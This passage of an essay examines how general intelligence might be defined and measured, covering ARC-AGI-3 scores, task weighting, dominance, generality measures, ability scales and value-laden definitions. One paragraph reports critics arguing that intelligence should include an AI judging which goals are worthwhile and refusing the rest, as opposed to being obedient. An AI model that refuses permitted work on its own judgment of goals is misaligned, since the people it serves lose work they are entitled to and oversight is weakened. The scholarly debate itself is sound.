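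In March, the Foundation was planning to publish official scores without any harness, because a specially designed one can contain its designers' solutions. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game and left it at 0 on another. But the Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's general memory features and contains no strategies for these games. The people in the study kept their memories between moves, so 99.9 per cent seems the fairer figure for comparing Astra with them. The lower figure is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

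With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest effort setting needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the test's makers, who had expected even a machine that could finish the games to need far more exploration than a person.

"Efficient" here refers only to the number of actions taken in the game, and thinking isn't counted, however long it takes. Chollet suggested in 2019 that one could also count computing, time, energy or risk, and the paper on ARC-AGI-3 calls the choice of a single measure "opinionated". Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $340 each. Human participants cost about $13 for each game they tried, before small bonuses. Astra learned from less experience than people did but cost more, and the definition of intelligence as efficiency doesn't specify which resource should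 count.

The test doesn't measure Astra's prior knowledge either. Chollet wrote that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it, and a model trained on an enormous amount of text has more than Core Knowledge. The designers tried to make the extra knowledge useless by inventing unfamiliar games, and GPT-5.5's confusion about Breakout suggests that such knowledge can even hinder a model. This makes it less likely that OpenAI got the result just by giving Astra more knowledge. But nobody has calculated the denominator of Chollet's formula for Astra, so its score is not a measurement of intelligence as he defines it.

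### Why the test's makers did not call Astra an AGI

ARC Prize was more cautious about Astra than OpenAI was. It called the results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was an AGI, which it defines as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize noted that they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It also said it had made clear at the launch that a top score would not prove a system was an AGI.

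This is consistent with the definition. "Any skill a human can" includes running a meeting and mending a roof as well as working out a puzzle game. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 would have been evidence that Astra was not an AGI, because people can learn these games. A perfect score removes that evidence, but it doesn't show that Astra can learn the other skills.

Some of the Foundation's other statements make the standard less clear. Its paper describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target". But if the target is what humans can learn, it stays roughly fixed as machines get closer to it. The tests can change without moving that target, and they have to, because each samples only a few skills and we learn little more from it once machines have mastered it.

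In December 2024, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. He and his colleagues quote this criterion in their report on the 2025 prize. However many attempts to create such a task fail, they don't prove that it's impossible, so the Foundation can always say that the right task hasn't been found yet. It could make the criterion practical by setting a limit in advance, such as a year's work by a team of a given size.

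The criterion also restricts what the next test can be. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself repeatedly. Ordinary people don't find either easy. A new test will still measure the same gap if ordinary people can solve its problems, but if most would fail, ARC Prize will have raised the standard for machines above the one in its definition.

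### Adaptation without a list of tasks

Chollet's approach needs a scope because it scores what a system has learned to do. The computer scientist Pei Wang tries to avoid needing one by not scoring the result. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Insufficient means that the system has limited processing power, must respond in time to tasks that may arrive at any moment, and must accept new tasks on any subject, as long as they come in a form it can take in.

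Wang considers a fixed ability the opposite of intelligence. A program that sorts lists perfectly has no intelligence, because it already has the knowledge and time it needs and its behavior will not change. Wang also thinks that searching through every possibility and picking the best, as AIXI does, is not an intelligent way to solve a problem. Legg and Hutter leave limits on computing out of their definition, while Wang thinks intelligence is needed only because of such limits.

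Wang doesn't want the definition to depend on human peculiarities, since "intelligence" would then mean the same as "human intelligence". The definition is supposed to apply to animals, groups and extraterrestrials as well. We should recognise an intelligent alien by whether it adapts to its environment, even if it is unlike us in every other way. The definition doesn't refer to wages, or in any obvious way to human interests.

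Wang says that "adaptation" refers to "the attempt, not the consequence", so an attempt can count as adaptation even if it fails. Suppose a crow learns that a café throws out scraps at noon and starts to arrive at noon. If the café closes down, the crow goes hungry, but its change of habit was still adaptive because its experience supported it. Similarly, the player in Legg and Hutter's story who says "yes" to the thirteenth banknote and gets shot made a good bet that turned out badly.

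Learning still has to be measured against a goal. If a crow started looking for food at midnight, when nothing in its experience suggested it would find any, its behaviour would have changed, but we would not call the change adaptive. To tell adaptation from mere change, we need to know what the system is trying to achieve and what its evidence supports. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* explicitly includes goals in its definition of intelligence, which is a system's ability "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources".

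"Adaptation" therefore brings in a standard of success, but the standard comes from the system's own goals. This is an advantage over universal intelligence, which gives a low score to any agent that ignores its rewards, however clever it is. Using the system's own goals also keeps human interests out, at least when deciding whether a system has any intelligence. For example, food is a crow's goal even if people don't value what it eats.

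Measuring learning helps much less with deciding how intelligent or general a system is. Wang accepts that intelligence comes in degrees. One system can be more intelligent than another by acquiring knowledge in more forms, reorganising it in more complicated ways or adapting more efficiently. These criteria can rank systems differently, just as scores on different tasks can. A crow may adapt quickly to changes in its food supply, and an octopus to changes in its hiding places. To say which adapts better overall, we have to decide which changes to include and how much each one counts.

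In a reply to Wang, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) suggest that success at tasks could play "a slightly larger role" in the definition. According to Chen, some people who define intelligence by adaptation would add up the results from every environment to get an overall score. Chen replies that nobody can list all the environments, so any test will use a biased sample. Even a complete list would need weights for the environments.

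Wang addresses generality by requiring that a system be open to new tasks. A thermostat that learns when a family gets home adapts to its surroundings with limited knowledge, but it fails this requirement because it can only control heating. The requirement therefore excludes narrow learners without needing a list of tasks. But it allows limits on the form in which tasks arrive, and those limits can restrict the range of tasks just as a list would. A thermostat that accepts only temperatures and times can't receive a request to translate French. Whether its inputs are too restricted depends on how wide a range of tasks we think a general system should be able to receive.

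In 2025 Michael Timothy Bennett, another computer scientist, also defined intelligence in terms of adaptation, and described AGI as an "artificial scientist". The idea is attractive because scientists find their own questions instead of working through a list of set problems. They then form hypotheses and test them, and can apply the same general method to stars, beetles or the price of bread. Science also has a standard of success that doesn't obviously depend on people, since a theory of planetary motion can be checked against the observed positions of the planets.

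One machine could predict the position of every grain of sand on a beach, and another could discover how inheritance works. The first might well make more correct predictions, but most people would say the second had done better science, because its discovery explains far more or because they care about living things and not about individual grains of sand. Explaining more brings back the problem of measuring how much a theory covers, and caring about living things is a human interest. An artificial scientist can choose its own questions, but to compare it with another we still have to decide how much each answer is worth.

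## Can two minds be compared without weighting tasks?

Two minds can be compared without deciding how much each answer or task is worth if one *dominates* the other, meaning that it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and his co-authors scored, with higher marks on seven and ties on the other three. People who disagree about how much mathematics should count relative to hearing can still agree that GPT-5 is ahead, unless they care only about the three abilities on which the models tie.

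Dividing clerical work into invoices and payslips can change which system has the higher average, but it can't create or destroy dominance if each system is as good at invoices as at payslips. Adding a different kind of task can destroy dominance, so it becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. If two systems were evenly matched and their results on different tasks were unrelated, the chance that one would win on every one of ten tasks would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 500.

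Some weighting may also be hidden in the scores. Each of GPT-5's ten scores is a total over smaller tests, so GPT-5 could dominate GPT-4 on the ten abilities and still do worse on some individual questions.

### Ranges of weights

In the example, neither system dominates, because A is better at invoices and B at mazes and number sequences. We can still work out which weights put each one ahead.

A's threshold of about 47 per cent on invoices assumed that the other two tasks share the remaining weight equally, which isn't necessary. If invoices have weight $w$, the maze $u$ and the number sequence $v$, A's lead over B is

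$$0.4w-0.4u-0.3v.$$

B gains most from weight on the maze. If invoices and the maze share all the weight, A leads only when invoices get more than 50 per cent of it. If the number sequence replaces the maze, that threshold falls to about 43 per cent.

| Weight on invoices | Which system leads |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | A, however the rest is divided |
| About 43% to 50% | It depends how the rest is divided |
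| Less than about 43% | B, however the rest is divided |

An accountant and a cartographer could both use this table without agreeing on the weights. It also shows how far apart their weights would have to be before their choices differed. If one gave invoices a weight of 20 per cent and the other 40, both would choose B.

Counting the weightings under which each system leads still involves a weighting, because the count treats every possible way to divide the weight among the tasks as equally important. The result also depends on which tasks are included. With the three tasks, A leads under about 29 per cent of the possible divisions, so B seems to be ahead in general. If we add payslips as a fourth task, A leads under about 55 per cent, although neither system has changed.

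### Why dominance needs a limited scope

Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another when the scope includes every computable environment. An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent dominates it, so every agent is Pareto optimal in this scope, including one that does nothing. Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from other agents.

To prove this, suppose that agent Q dominates agent P. If Q ever scores higher than P, the two must at some point choose differently after the same experience. For example, after three particular rounds, P might go left and Q might go right. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that reproduces those three rounds, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that goes left and no further reward to any other. P beats Q there, so Q doesn't dominate P. They call such environments "buddy environments"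 because each one favors one agent over its rivals. A computer can simulate the environment in this example by storing three rounds and one action, even if no computer could calculate P's whole strategy.

The theorem also holds for much smaller classes of environments, because a buddy environment needs only a finite number of internal states. Banning eternal punishments wouldn't change the result, since a single small bonus for going left is enough to stop Q from dominating P.

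Buddy environments are contrived and nobody would put one in a test, which is why GPT-5 can dominate GPT-4 on a list of ten abilities. But whoever excludes contrived environments has to decide which ones are contrived, and that decision sets the scope. Keeping them but giving them very small weights would mean weighting tasks again.

### From tasks to abilities

Another approach uses test results to estimate a property of the system that doesn't depend on the mix of questions. In *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) distinguishes task-oriented evaluation, which measures skill on a particular set of problems (for example, the share of a system's translations that judges accept), from ability-oriented evaluation, which tries to estimate the abilities behind that skill.

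In the high jump, for example, an athlete's success rate depends on where the officials set the bar, but the height the athlete clears half the time does not, as long as the officials try enough heights to find it.

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described mental tests in similar terms in 1927, in a passage that Hernández-Orallo (2017) quotes in *From Tasks to Tests*. Thorndike's "altitude" is the difficulty at which someone reaches a given rate of success, "width" is the rate of success at a given difficulty, and "area" is the total number of tasks done correctly. An ordinary test score is an area, so two people can get the same score with very different altitudes. But mental tasks have no scale of difficulty as obvious as the height of a bar in centimetres.

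### A measure of generality

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start by assuming that a scale of difficulty exists. If $\psi(h)$ is the share of problems of difficulty $h$ that an agent solves, its *capability* $\Psi$ and its *spread* $S$ are

$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh,\qquad S=\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\Psi^2}.$$

An agent's capability is the area under its curve of success against difficulty. Spread is zero if the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, and rises if the agent fails on easy problems while solving harder ones. Generality is 1 divided by the spread.

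Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with the same number of problems at every level, and four agents each solve half of the problems.

| Agent | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| D | Everything up to 4, half from 4 to 6, nothing above | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| E | Half the problems at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
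| F | Nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

For agent D, the second integral is 13, so the spread is $\sqrt{26-25}=1$. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a version of generality that runs from −1 to 1, where C scores 1, E scores 0 and F scores −1.

If two agents both have perfect generality, the more capable one solves every problem the other solves. It does at least as well on every task, so comparing them requires no weights.

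Unlike *g*, this measure can describe a single individual. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes to 496 people. No factor explained more than about 12 per cent of the variance, so there was no dominant general factor. But some people were very general, consistently solving the easier mazes and failing only on the harder ones. About 13 per cent had negative scores on the normalised scale, meaning they tended to fail on the easier mazes.

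The measure can also detect specialists. On letter series like those in the C-test, two programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people. They solved some difficult series that fitted their pattern but failed on simpler ones that didn't.

In data comparing people with Q-learning, apparently from the test with Good and Evil, the two had similar capability, but Q-learning scored as more general. This means only that its success on those exercises followed their difficulty more closely. The measure can't detect gaps outside the test's scope, so a calculator that did every sum up to some difficulty would have perfect generality on a test of sums.

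It also contains weights. The share of problems an agent solves at each level depends on the mix of problems there, and the area under the curve counts each unit of difficulty equally. Suppose one agent solves everything up to difficulty 5 and another solves half of everything up to 9. Their capabilities are 5 and 4.5. Squaring all the difficulties keeps the problems in the same order but changes the capabilities to 25 and 40.5, which puts the second agent ahead.

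### Where does difficulty come from?

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues derive difficulty either from the problem itself or from how other agents do on it. If a problem counts as easy because most agents solve it, the difficulty scale depends on which agents take the test. A developer could change the scale by entering a thousand copies of one unusual program.

Measuring difficulty by features of the problem avoids this, but there are usually several features to choose from. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that identify iris species from petal and sepal measurements, and two reasonable measures of difficulty gave different winners. The first was how many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to a different species. On this scale, a neural network was the most capable program and a kind of decision tree was the most general. The second was how many conditions a decision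 tree needed to classify the flower. On that scale, a linear discriminant, which is a simple statistical method, was the most capable and a support vector machine was the most general.

A low generality score can also result from an unsuitable difficulty scale. Ten rats had to tell a new smell from smells they had already met, and the number of smells to remember served as the measure of difficulty. Most of the rats did almost as well with many smells as with few, so their generality was low. The rats may be erratic, but it seems at least as likely that the number of smells isn't what makes the task hard for them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that the result casts doubt on the idea of a fixed memory capacity beyond which the rats would fail.

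The C-test's measure of complexity for letter series has no obvious connection with human interests, yet it predicted fairly well which series people found hard. However, the measure is based on program length, so it depends on the choice of reference machine.

### Eighteen scales

A single scale of difficulty hides the different reasons a problem can be hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. Eleven scales are for cognitive abilities, such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five are for knowledge of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences and of everyday life. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer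 it.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks by following a written guide for each scale. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five of the paper's authors. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models from three families: OpenAI's models, Meta's LLaMA and DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models.

A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it has an even chance of success, judged on questions that demand no more of any other ability. For example, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. If the test contained only the hardest of these questions, its score would fall below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3.

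In the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) use the scales to explain why one small DeepSeek model scored 90.5 per cent on one test of mathematical reasoning and 13.3 per cent on another. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical question on the first test required a level of 2 or less on these scales, while one on the second required about 4 or even 5.

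The ratings also help to predict success on new tasks. For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. To test the predictions, they paired a question the model got right with one it got wrong, and checked whether the program had given the first a higher chance of success. Guessing would be right half the time.

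| Questions from | Prediction from the 18 scales and a measure of guessability | Prediction by a language model trained on the questions' text |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

These averages give more weight to the more accurate models. The advantage on new tasks is small, but it grows as the questions become less familiar, as we would expect if the scales measured something that carries over between tasks. The models are old now, and the test had few questions at level 5 or above, so Zhou and colleagues would need to extend it to measure the limits of current models.

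A profile of this kind can show which of two systems is more intelligent only if one dominates the other, scoring at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. But it can also show which is more likely to succeed at a particular task, which is often all that someone choosing a system for a job needs to know. A system with 5 for logic and 3 for history would be the better choice for a logic puzzle, and a system with the reverse scores would be better for a question about the Habsburgs.

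A change in wages wouldn't affect a system's profile, but the list of scales reflects human interests. The list derives from a set of 14 abilities, which Hernández-Orallo presents in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, and draws on research into people, other animals and machines. Researchers had already used the same set to analyse tasks from worker surveys and occupational databases. The knowledge scales divide knowledge into subjects much as universities do, and the one for everyday knowledge includes athletes and local traditions.

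Anyone can check how well the list predicts, but the results give mixed support for keeping all of it. In the 2025 paper, six of the dimensions predicted about as well as the full set, so prediction alone gives little reason to keep the others. The 2026 paper, however, reports that none of the subsets or rival lists came close to the full list in predictive or explanatory power.

People also determine the levels. Zhou and colleagues stress that a model's profile doesn't depend on the other models, which is an advantage over *g*. But their rule of thumb in 2025 was that about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, so one in ten can answer at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. This makes different scales comparable, because a level-4 question in law is about as hard for people as a level-4 question in logic. If schools taught everyone contract law, the law questions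 would move down the scale. A system with equal abilities in law and logic would then appear worse at law, even though its answers hadn't changed.

### An argument that needs only one ability

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues about superhuman machines without measuring general intelligence. He starts from an argument by the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a definition by dominance, meaning that the machine must be better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

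Chalmers noticed that the argument needs only one *self-amplifying* capacity, rather than all intellectual activities. A capacity is self-amplifying if a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems that have it. The ability to design machines might be such a capacity. If other abilities we care about, such as scientific reasoning, are correlated with it, they will rise too. Someone who agrees with Gopnik that general intelligence doesn't exist can accept every step of this argument.

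Chalmers avoids weighting different abilities by choosing one, but he still needs a scale to measure it. Suppose the first machine has a design ability of 1 and each machine builds a successor that is 10 per cent better. The 25th successor is more than ten times as good as the first machine. If the gains are instead 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, every machine is still better than the one before, but none ever reaches 2. To know which of these will happen, we need to know how much better each machine is than its predecessor. That is hard to say if one machine designs faster chips and another designs more reliable software.

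In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter replies to Chalmers by asking what it could mean for intelligence to explode, a question he thought Chalmers had left out. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of the hypothesis, including Chalmers, haven't given enough support for their assumptions about how fast machines would improve. That objection would remain even if everyone agreed on how to measure design ability.

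Chalmers's criterion for choosing the main capacity is unusually independent of human interests, because it depends only on whether the capacity helps to produce more of itself. Human interests do affect which other abilities matter to the argument. Scientific reasoning, for example, matters because people care whether machines have it.

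## Does every definition of intelligence contain human values?

Chalmers's argument needs only one ability, but people still decide which other abilities are worth arguing about. Some critics think every definition of intelligence, however abstract, involves a similar choice. Calling someone intelligent is partly praise, so whoever defines the word decides which kinds of behaviour deserve praise. Leaving wages, jobs and even people out of the formula doesn't remove that decision, and may only make it harder to notice.

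In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) apply this objection to AGI, arguing that definitions of it "always depend on assumptions about what is valuable to some group". They say values shape both what people count as intelligence and which technologies they consider worth building. If they are right, no definition can be independent of human interests.

Whether to build something is a question of values, but it is separate from the question of what the thing would be like. Nearly everyone would object to building a deadlier flu virus, but their objections would not make it less deadly. The argument that every definition of intelligence contains human values must therefore rest on the concept of intelligence itself.

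### Thick concepts

A *thick concept* both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the name to a 1985 book by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Calling an act bad evaluates it without describing it much, while calling it selfish also means that someone put themselves ahead of others, so not every bad act is selfish.

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in treating intelligence as a thick concept, like health or open-mindedness. The word is meant to describe what people can do, but it is also a term of praise.

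A detective can call a burglar intelligent while wishing that the burglar were stupid, because the detective is praising the burglar's skill without approving of the burglary. Calling the burglar intelligent therefore requires a standard of success, but that standard can come from the burglar's own goals, as in Wang's definition.

Philosophers disagree about whether a thick concept's description can be separated from its evaluation. John McDowell argued that outsiders who don't understand the point of a value word can't work out how to apply it to new cases. Someone who can't imagine the sexual morality behind "lewd", for example, might never learn which acts it describes. If "intelligent" works the same way, no value-free formula will match its ordinary use. But an outsider could apply a technical definition, such as the share of a fixed set of puzzles that a system solves, without caring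 about puzzles.

Psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham note that definitions of intelligence vary between and within cultures. They suggest studying *g* instead, since its boundaries are defined statistically. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* doesn't settle how to divide up the narrower abilities below it, and that researchers still have to judge which results matter.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also accuse AI researchers of importing *g* and its problems into their field. They include the 2021 paper by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues in this criticism, which seems unfair because that paper's measure of generality doesn't depend on *g*.

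### Mixed claims

Thick concepts can affect the results of science as well as its vocabulary. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical claim about a cause or correlation a *mixed claim* if the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. One example is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, satisfaction with life, or good functioning, and choosing one of these means taking a view about what is good for people.

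"Training on more data makes a model more intelligent" would also be a mixed claim if the definition of "intelligent" reflected a view about which abilities are worth having. Experiments could still show that the claim was false.

The choice of definition limits what researchers can find. Alexandrova points out that a life satisfaction questionnaire can't identify a person who is doing well but constantly complains. Similarly, a test made up only of tasks that people can do will never reveal an ability that people lack.

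### Tasks, success and mistakes

Values might enter a definition of intelligence through the choice of tasks, the standard of success or the penalty for mistakes. Each possibility needs a separate argument.

Nobody can test a system on everything, so people tend to choose the tasks they care about. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a machine must walk into an average American home and make coffee. Morris and colleagues left out physical tasks. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, though they accepted that the models were weak at arithmetic and factual accuracy. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that the pair never explained why these abilities mattered less than translation or writing code.

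The purpose of a test also affects how much each task should count. Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that one scale is best for all three. Someone worried about cyberattacks would presumably give hacking more weight than a school choosing a tutor would.

HELM's designers openly present their choice of tasks for the language model benchmark as a value judgment. For example, they include detecting abusive text because it matters to society. An earlier benchmark, SuperGLUE, averages the scores on eight tasks to measure progress towards general-purpose understanding of English. According to Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, critics think its designers chose those tasks largely for convenience.

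Values often determine the choice of tasks, but they don't have to. Legg and Veness had a computer generate their environments at random. One could also draw tasks from a hat, which would be arbitrary but would not express a view about what matters.

The standard of success can reflect values too. Computer vision systems rely much more on texture and much less on shape than people do when identifying objects, but most benchmarks give full marks for the right label whichever one the system used. Many of these systems also make mistakes after changes to an image that no person would notice, but this lowers their score only if the benchmark's designers chose to test for it.

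AI researchers often define intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. On this view, a machine that fills the world with paperclips could be extremely intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest an alternative in which intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing and refusing the rest. They think the choice between these definitions depends on whether we want obedient machines or machines that can disagree with us.

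Researchers could measure the ability to achieve goals separately from the ability to choose them, and give the two different names. People's preferences would then determine only which kind of machine to build. A definition of intelligence that includes choosing goals depends more on human values than one that includes only achieving them. An examiner can check whether a machine has made paperclips without having any opinion about paperclips, but can't grade its choice of goals without deciding which goals are worthwhile.

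The argument from mistakes is more general. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists need a level of confidence at which to accept a hypothesis, and that this level depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose the hypothesis is that a machine meets some definition of AGI, and its probability is $p$. If a false announcement costs $F$ and a missed AGI costs $M$, it is worth making the announcement when

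$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

An investor who thinks a false announcement is nine times as bad as a missed AGI should wait until the probability that a machine is AGI is above 90 per cent. A safety regulator who thinks the reverse should act once it is above 10 per cent. If the evidence puts it at 60 per cent, the regulator will act and the investor will wait because their values differ, even though they agree about the machine.

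Arriving at 60 per cent also required deciding when the evidence was good enough, but so does measuring the mass of an electron. Rudner meant his argument to apply to all of science, so it can't show that intelligence is a special case. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use a version of it to argue that social and political values *should* influence definitions of AGI, because the definitions could have large social effects. Someone could accept that recommendation without believing that every existing definition already contains such values.

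### How would a fool do it?

People in different cultures can disagree about what a clever answer is. In the best-known example, Michael Cole, Joseph Glick and their colleagues asked Kpelle people in Liberia to sort 20 familiar objects from four categories, including foods and tools. The participants paired objects that were used together, such as a knife with an orange because the knife cuts the orange, instead of making one pile for each category. They often added that a wise man would do it this way. When an exasperated experimenter eventually asked how a fool would do it, they made four neat piles, one for each category.

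This is a wonderful story, but it isn't well documented. Glick told it in a 1975 review chapter as an episode, not the result of a controlled experiment, and he didn't report how many people answered the question about the fool.

Alexander Luria's interviews are better documented. Luria, a Soviet psychologist, led expeditions to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in 1931 and 1932, and published the results in the 1970s with long quotations and counts for each group. In one task, he showed people a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which did not belong. Many villagers who had never been to school wanted to keep the log, because the tools were useless without it. When the interviewer mentioned someone who had left out the log, one villager guessed that this person had plenty of firewood. Young people with only a year or two of schooling tended to group the tools together.

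Luria concluded that schooling and new forms of work had changed how people thought. However, his groups were small and differed in more than their education. The Kpelle story suggests another explanation for such results, that people can sort by category but think it silly. A sorting test would then measure ability combined with agreement about what the examiner wants, much as universal intelligence measures ability combined with willingness to pursue reward.

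These cases are good evidence that a standard of success can be local, but they don't show that nothing can be measured independently of that standard. Answers to the question about the fool showed that people could sort by category, whether or not anyone admired it. A researcher could ask each person to sort both ways and record how well they did each. The researcher would have to choose between the wise man's method and the fool's only to say who was *more intelligent*.

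### Ranking people

Institutions have used such choices to decide what happens to people. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties so that schools could teach them separately. For much of the twentieth century, British schools used intelligence tests to sort children into longer, more academic courses and shorter, less academic ones. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite work by Stephen Cave on how the idea of intelligence has helped people justify dominating others.

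Spearman argued for a single general ability, *g*, while Louis Thurstone favoured several separate abilities. Anderson, following Stephen Jay Gould, argued that this statistical dispute was partly a political one about whether people's abilities form a single social hierarchy.

Using a ranking can also make it look accurate. If a school gives fewer resources to children with low scores, those children will probably do worse later, which makes the original test look like a good predictor. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li see a similar risk for AI. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, involve matching sequences. This suits transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Success on such a benchmark attracts money and researchers to transformers, which improves them further, while other approaches may never get the same chance to improve.

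This history is a good reason to be careful with any single ranking of minds, but it doesn't show that tests measure only the values of the people who use them. Armies have rejected recruits for being too short, but height is still a physical quantity that doesn't depend on what an army wants. A composite score depends more on people's values, because it doesn't exist until someone chooses the weights, and a person who wants a particular hierarchy can choose weights that produce it.

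Companies could define machine intelligence in ways that suit them. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, write that definitions of AGI mostly suit the "economic arrangements" of those trying to build it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies. Their examples include the OpenAI Charter and the threshold of $100 billion in profit. The profit threshold is a strong example because it came from the investors' terms. The criticism fits Legg and Hutter's measure much less well, because nobody can compute it exactly and a company would have trouble using it to announce success. When a definition benefits a company, that is a reason to check it, but the definition could still be a good one.

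### Choosing a measure and measuring

People's interests can lead them to measure something without becoming part of the result. Doctors measure temperature because they care about fevers, but whether a patient's temperature is 39 degrees doesn't depend on what anyone cares about.

The critics accept much of this. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li say that once researchers have settled questions such as which tasks to use and which kinds of validity matter, they should evaluate the research using only *epistemic* values, which help to find the truth. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) apply the distinction to their own work. They accept that definitions of AGI are thick and that their own label, "True Intelligence", implies that other kinds aren't genuine, but they deny that their five conditions for it are evaluative. For example, whether a system can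 revise its knowledge without retraining doesn't depend on whether anyone approves.

Temperature is an easy case because it is a single quantity. Toxicity is a closer comparison to intelligence because it varies by species. Xylitol, a sweetener that is safe for people, can kill dogs but seems to do cats little harm. Permethrin, which is in many flea treatments for dogs, can kill cats. People study these differences because they care about their pets, but that doesn't affect the lethal dose.

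Now suppose someone asks which substance is more toxic overall. The answer depends on how much dogs count relative to cats, which toxicologists can't discover in a laboratory. If a dog owner chooses the weights, their preference for dogs affects the answer, not just their reason for asking. General intelligence is more like overall toxicity than like temperature, because it combines results on different tasks. The critics' argument is strongest here, because the values used to choose the weights affect the result.

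### Stating the condition

Someone who doesn't want to weigh harm to dogs against harm to cats can say that xylitol is more toxic *to dogs*. A definition of general intelligence can be conditional in the same way, so a researcher can say that a system is general relative to a particular scope, weighting and threshold. People who object to the scope can still agree that the statement is true.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel made a related distinction in 1961 between *appraising*, which means judging something by an ideal one endorses, and *estimating*, which means judging how far it has the features that the ideal describes. An estimating claim about well-being has the form "If well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes reduce it." A scientist can test this claim without endorsing the view that well-being is life satisfaction.

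Alexandrova objects that this only moves the values, since someone still has to choose the first half. Researchers can't study every conception of well-being that people have held, and leaving the choice to philosophers or the public would waste what scientists have learned. Developmental psychologists, for example, believe that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being partly because they know what happens to orphans in institutions. Choosing a definition also leads to further choices, since a psychologist who defines well-being as authentic happiness then has to decide what counts as authentic.

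Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies that a scientist could pick a conception simply because nobody has studied it yet. If scientists do know more about values, philosophers and democratic bodies can consult them. Peters also thinks conditional claims help with two dangers Alexandrova describes: failing to notice one's own value judgments, and imposing them on people with good reason to reject them. A reader who sees "if well-being is life satisfaction" can notice the assumption and reject it.

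Peters seems right that a complete conditional claim doesn't commit anyone to the values behind it. But Alexandrova is right that completing it can take a lot of work. In a test of detecting abusive text, the designers have to decide whose judgment of abuse to use, whether to allow for differences between countries, and how to handle disagreement among the people labelling the text. The condition has to include all of these decisions. A chess test needs far fewer, because the rules already determine who has won. Measures in other fields can also involve many such decisions. LSE's *Measurement requires compromises* (2026) describes work on economic inequality by Alessandra Basso and Alexandrova, who conclude that researchers have to balance competing demands on a measure case by case.

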